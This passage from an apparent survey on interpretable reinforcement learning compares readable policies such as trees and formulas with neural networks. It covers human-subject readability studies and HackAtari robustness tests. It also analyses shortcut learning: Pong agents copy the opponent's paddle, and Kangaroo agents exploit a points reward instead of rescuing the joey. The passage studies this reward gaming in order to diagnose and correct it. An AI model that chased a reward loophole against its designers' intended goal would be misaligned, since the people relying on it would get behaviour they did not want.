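Using concepts improved both reward and readability. When Lu and colleagues fitted slicing formulas to the raw measurements instead of the concepts, the reward was 0.583 and the formulas grew to 78 symbols. A designer who used the raw measurements would have seen a much steeper trade-off between interpretability and reward than the task requires.

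The symbol counts, like NEXUS's rule counts, leave out some neural parts. Here, those parts are the learned encoders that compute the concepts and a small network that estimates whether an action is risky. If the estimated risk is too high, the controller replaces the action with one that worked in a similar situation. Without this safeguard and a set of fixed corrections, the slicing reward fell from 0.782 to 0.622. An engineer who read only the formulas would therefore sometimes predict the wrong action.

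### Why a simpler policy sometimes scores higher

When a tree outscores a large neural network, it has benefited from the network's search loss, as the concept policies did in the game of tag. For example, the LunarLander tree scored 233 and its teacher 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted, meaning that it had adapted to accidents of its training that don't help in new episodes, and that the simpler copy generalised better. The teacher was also weak, since Marton and colleagues' network scored 241 on the same task, which the tree roughly matched. Some networks also choose actions partly at random, so a copy that always takes the most common action may score higher because it leaves out the occasional bad choice.

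Overfitting can also happen inside a tree. A branch deep in a large tree may depend on a handful of recorded states, and its action may be right only for those. Ringer and Tokic say their Acrobot tree temporarily improved as it shrank because pruning removed such branches. Kohler and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Pong. Another possible explanation is that they trained every student network with a software library's default settings, and some might have done better with tuning.

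Sometimes the larger policy is harder to train. In the simulation with several lanes, the large network averaged 1,012 over five training runs with a standard error of 141, while the tree's standard error was about 7. Some of the network's runs must have gone badly. For a team that can do only a few runs, the tree's reliability is an advantage, even if a perfectly trained network would match the tree.

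### What happens when people read the policies

The evidence from human participants comes from a few small experiments and one larger one. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave 15 people three policies for balancing a pole (a decision tree, a list of rules and a neural network) and asked them what each policy would do in five states. Participants worked faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated them easier to interpret and use. The researchers had already simplified the network to make the arithmetic manageable. After seeing the full version, participants consistently said they would have given up on it.

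Paleja and colleagues asked 34 people to calculate the acceleration and lane change that a driving policy would choose. Each person did this three times each with a decision tree, the tree written out as a paragraph, and a neural network. They got more answers right with the tree than with the network, and both the tree and the paragraph took less time than the network. They did about equally well with the tree and the paragraph. People were fastest and most accurate on the first attempt, perhaps because they got tired or the first questions were easier.

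Being easier to work out in your head than a neural network is a low standard for a decision tree. Given the curves of reward against complexity, a harder question is how quickly understanding declines as a tree grows from 8 leaves to 32 or 1,000. Neither experiment varied the size of the tree, so their results don't show how many leaves are too many.

The size of the trade-off probably depends on the reader. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) compared trees, programs and written descriptions in a study of 231 people recruited online. Trees helped people predict the agent's actions more accurately, but people preferred to use the text. Those with little computing experience also made better predictions from a modified version of the text than from the tree or the program. An engineer may therefore be able to read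 a tree that someone working beside the robot cannot.

Prediction tests have limits too. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends also timing people and checking whether their speed is related to their accuracy, but even a fast, correct answer may not show much understanding. Qian and colleagues had people work out the next action of a MsPacman tree by hand. The tree's inputs have no names, so someone could get every answer right without knowing whether a ghost was nearby. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) set a similar task for 30 people who had already studied reinforcement learning.

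Trees may not be the most readable form. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026) distilled the policy of a simulated grass-eating creature into a formula. The creature moves left, up or right, wherever there is most grass, unless its age (on a scale from 0 to 1) is greater than all three amounts of grass, in which case it moves down. The formula matched the neural network in 509 of 512 random situations. Wang and colleagues argue that even a tree with five tests is harder to understand, because a reader has to trace each path separately. This is plausible for a rule that compares several quantities, which trees express badly, but the argument relies on one example that they haven't tested on readers.

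## When the higher reward comes from unintended behaviour

A network can earn reward by relying on a factor its designers would have rejected, or by doing something they never wanted. When it does, part of the reward gap between the network and a readable policy is not a real loss, though the comparisons so far have counted it as one. Pong and Kangaroo are the best-documented cases, and they needed different remedies.

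### Following the wrong paddle

In Pong, the game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down, so the paddle stays close to the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6%.

With a correlation of 0.996, an agent hardly needs to use the ball's position. A straight-line prediction of the ball's height from the opponent's has a typical error of √(1 − 0.996²), or about 9% of the standard deviation of the ball's height. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in the 156 pixels that the agent's paddle can cover, the error is about 4 pixels, and the paddle is 16 pixels tall. The ball also flickers, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

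The researchers discovered this shortcut by reading a decision tree from one of their SCoBots. In the state they looked at, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then tested their agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent is invisible but plays as before. The trees and the neural networks that play from pixels both fell to the level of random play.

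Importance maps had not revealed the problem. For the neural networks, they highlighted the ball and both paddles. Such a map looks much the same whether an agent watches the opponent's paddle in order to aim past it, as a good player might, or merely copies its height.

Following the maps over time doesn't solve this. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked ten agents on each of three custom versions of Pong. The agents attended first to the displayed scores, then the ball, then the opponent's paddle and finally their own. Their play improved around the time of this last shift. These results show something about how agents learn, but not what they do with the opponent's position.

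A tree doesn't make the shortcut obvious either. Emunds and colleagues print a SCoBots tree for Pong with 31 tests. The ball appears in 26 of them and the opponent's paddle in only five, so a reader who counted would conclude that the agent relies mainly on the ball. One test subtracts the opponent's height from the ball's horizontal position, which has no obvious meaning. Reading the tree is mainly useful for suggesting what to hide. To learn how much the tree depends on the opponent, someone still has to run it with the opponent hidden.

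### Removing the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues corrected the fault by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining. The new agents could play both normal Pong and the version with the hidden opponent. In the normal game, they scored about the same as agents that could see the opponent. Ye and colleagues' Pong agents, whose seven concepts also left out the opponent, earned the highest possible score.

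Changing the reward also worked. When the researchers gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle near the ball's height, it learned to play without relying on the opponent, which it could still see. The extra reward also made early learning easier. A beginner agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with roughly every 2,200 before.

Neither remedy requires a readable action selector. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a neural agent that learned from a demonstrator who kept checking the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. The training method was designed to discount such factors, and the agent learned to track only the ball. It won by hitting the ball into the corners, where the opponent couldn't return it.

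To remove a concept, someone has to suspect it and know that the agent can do the task without it. An algorithm that selects concepts by their effect on action values, like the one by Raman and colleagues, might well keep the opponent's paddle. If the network that estimates those values relies on the paddle, its estimates will change when the paddle moves, and the concept will look important.

People can also remove useful information. This may be why guidance lowered the SCoBots' score in Boxing, where the researchers had deleted the information about how the opponent was moving.

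### Points for punching monkeys

In Kangaroo, according to the game's documentation, a mother kangaroo has to reach the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. The player also earns points for punching monkeys, and Delfosse and colleagues report that this earns more in total than climbing. Agents therefore tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight.

This fault differs from the one in Pong. The Kangaroo agent attends to the right objects and does what the reward encourages, but the reward doesn't match the goal in the documentation. Removing the monkeys from the concepts would be a poor remedy, because the agent also has to avoid them.

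The researchers added a reward for progress instead. On each floor, the agent earned extra for moving left or right along the route to the joey and for moving up. These guided agents scored 100% for level completion, while the unguided SCoBots and the pixel networks did not complete the level. The guided agents also had the highest game score of the three types of agent, at 4,050, compared with 3,035 for a human player.

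The intended behaviour scored highest even though punching yields more reward, probably because the other agents had trained for only 20 million frames each and hadn't learned to punch well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained a pixel network for 200 million frames, and it scored 13,525.

The guided tree scores about 9,500 points, or 70%, less than that network, but this gap does not measure the reward lost to readability. The two were trained differently, and the network apparently never learned to reach the joey, which the tree was trained to do. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and coconuts, leaving the kangaroo a safe climb, the network scored 0.

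The guided agent may also have learned a shortcut. The extra reward indicates which way to go on each floor, so the agent could finish by alternating between left and right without ever learning to look for a ladder. Completing the same level every time doesn't rule this out, but moving the ladders would test for it. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in editable code, so researchers can now move Kangaroo's ladders or penalise punching. Agents found the same shortcuts in the rebuilt Kangaroo as in the original, so the shortcuts are not specific to the original software.

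### Games made easier

An agent's score may fall on a harder game only because of the extra difficulty, so Blüml and colleagues made games easier. They used a tool called HackAtari, which alters a game's memory while it runs, to create about 30 variations of 17 Atari games. They then tested six kinds of neural agent that had trained only on the original games.

To check that the variations were easier, the researchers also recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 128. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a variation of it for another 15. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games.

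The table shows scores before and after the change for people and for two of the neural agents. PPO is the standard algorithm from earlier comparisons, and IMPALA is a method that trains a more complex network. IMPALA's agents coped best overall:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
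| Freeway (cross a busy road): all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite (jump between ice floes): floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| MsPacman: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Even IMPALA's agents lost more than half their score in 10 of the 15 games that people played. In Freeway, the PPO agent could cross the road in moving traffic but usually failed when every car was parked.

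Agents that receive objects instead of pixels did better, but most of them failed too. Colour changes hardly affected them. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But most gameplay changes caused large losses. In Frostbite, the best object-based agent's score fell from 2,821 to 60, and in Kangaroo without threats, all the object-based agents scored 0.

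Pong was an exception. Two neural agents that saw the objects with the background removed scored 12 against the opponent that stands still, compared with −15 for the ordinary network. Both agents could still see the opponent's paddle, so seeing it doesn't always lead an agent to depend on it.

The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. People always played the easier version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning as they played it, while the agents could not learn during the test. People also started from much lower scores than the agents in most of the games. In Pong, people still lost to the motionless opponent by 12 points, only three fewer than the PPO network. The study shows convincingly that agents fail where people improve, but some of the human improvement probably came from practice.

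### Telling a shortcut from a breakdown

A fall in score after a game is altered doesn't prove that the agent was using a shortcut. When Blüml and colleagues coloured the player's boxer red in Boxing, the PPO network's score dropped from 99 to −1. The network may have had a sensible strategy but stopped recognising its own boxer. Hiding the opponent in Pong has the same weakness as a test, since a network might fail only because it has never seen a screen without an opponent.

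*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a more precise test for robots that follow instructions in words. In training, task A always comes with one visual cue and task B with another, although neither cue matters to the task. In the test, the robot is told to do task A but sees the cue for B. If it attempts B, it has followed the cue, but if it does neither task, it has failed in some other way. The shortcut rate is the share of test runs in which the robot attempts the task suggested by the cue.

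The same idea would work in Pong. Researchers could put the ball near the bottom of the screen and the opponent's paddle near the top, then see which way the agent moves. The opponent that stands still creates some of these situations, because its paddle no longer follows the ball.

This test works on any network, readable or not, but someone has to suspect the right cue first, which is the best argument for readable policies here. Researchers had trained neural agents on Atari games since 2013, but Delfosse and colleagues say that nobody had identified the Pong shortcut before they read the tree. The tree had learned the same shortcut as the networks, so being readable made the fault easier to find but did not prevent it.

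Agents can also become more robust without a readable policy. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., 2026) gave a neural network each object's position relative to the player instead of its screen position. An object five pixels to the player's right then looks the same wherever the player is, so the agent learns the right response only once. On HackAtari's variations, this network lost 4% of its score, while an identical network with screen positions lost 30%. In the normal versions of 13 games, its score also rose from 0.54 to 1.10, on a scale where 1 is human level. The gain came entirely from better inputs, which weakens the case for making the action selector readable as well if robustness is the only aim.

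### Whether the lost reward was worth having

The case for giving up the extra reward is strongest when conditions might change. The PPO network in the table scored 18 against the usual Pong opponent and −15 against the one that stands still. Suppose a readable policy scored 17 against both. If p is the chance of meeting the changed opponent, the network averages 18 − 33p, which is below 17 whenever p is more than about 3%. The readable policy would score one point lower in the original game, but it would be the better choice unless the opponent was almost certain to stay the same.

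On this view, a designer should distrust reward that depends on a factor nobody can justify. High training scores don't justify the factor, because a shortcut also produces high scores while training conditions last. The agent may also score just as well without the factor, as in Pong.

The same facts can also be used to argue that an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball is playing Pong well. The opponent never changes, the ball flickers, and the paddle indicates the ball's height to within a few pixels. A tennis player similarly watches the other player's racket as well as the ball. On this view, people call the behaviour a shortcut because they have in mind other versions of Pong that were not part of the agent's task.

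A list of familiar concepts also limits an agent to what people already think is relevant. If a better strategy depends on something else, the agent can't find it, and people won't learn that it exists. The lost points in Boxing may be a small example. In a task that people understand less well, they might not notice that a relevant concept was missing.

Designers can settle some of these disputes by training the agent with and without the unfamiliar factor. If reward is the same without the factor, as it was in Pong, they have little reason to keep it. If reward falls, they can separate the factor from whatever it normally accompanies and test whether it still raises reward. If it does so in every situation where people plan to use the agent, they have a good reason to add it to the list of concepts.

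The dispute over Kangaroo is about what the agent is for, so no such experiment can settle it. The network's 13,525 points are worth very little if the aim is to free the joey. If the aim is to score points, punching monkeys is the right behaviour, and the guided agent gives up reward for a goal that appears only in the documentation.
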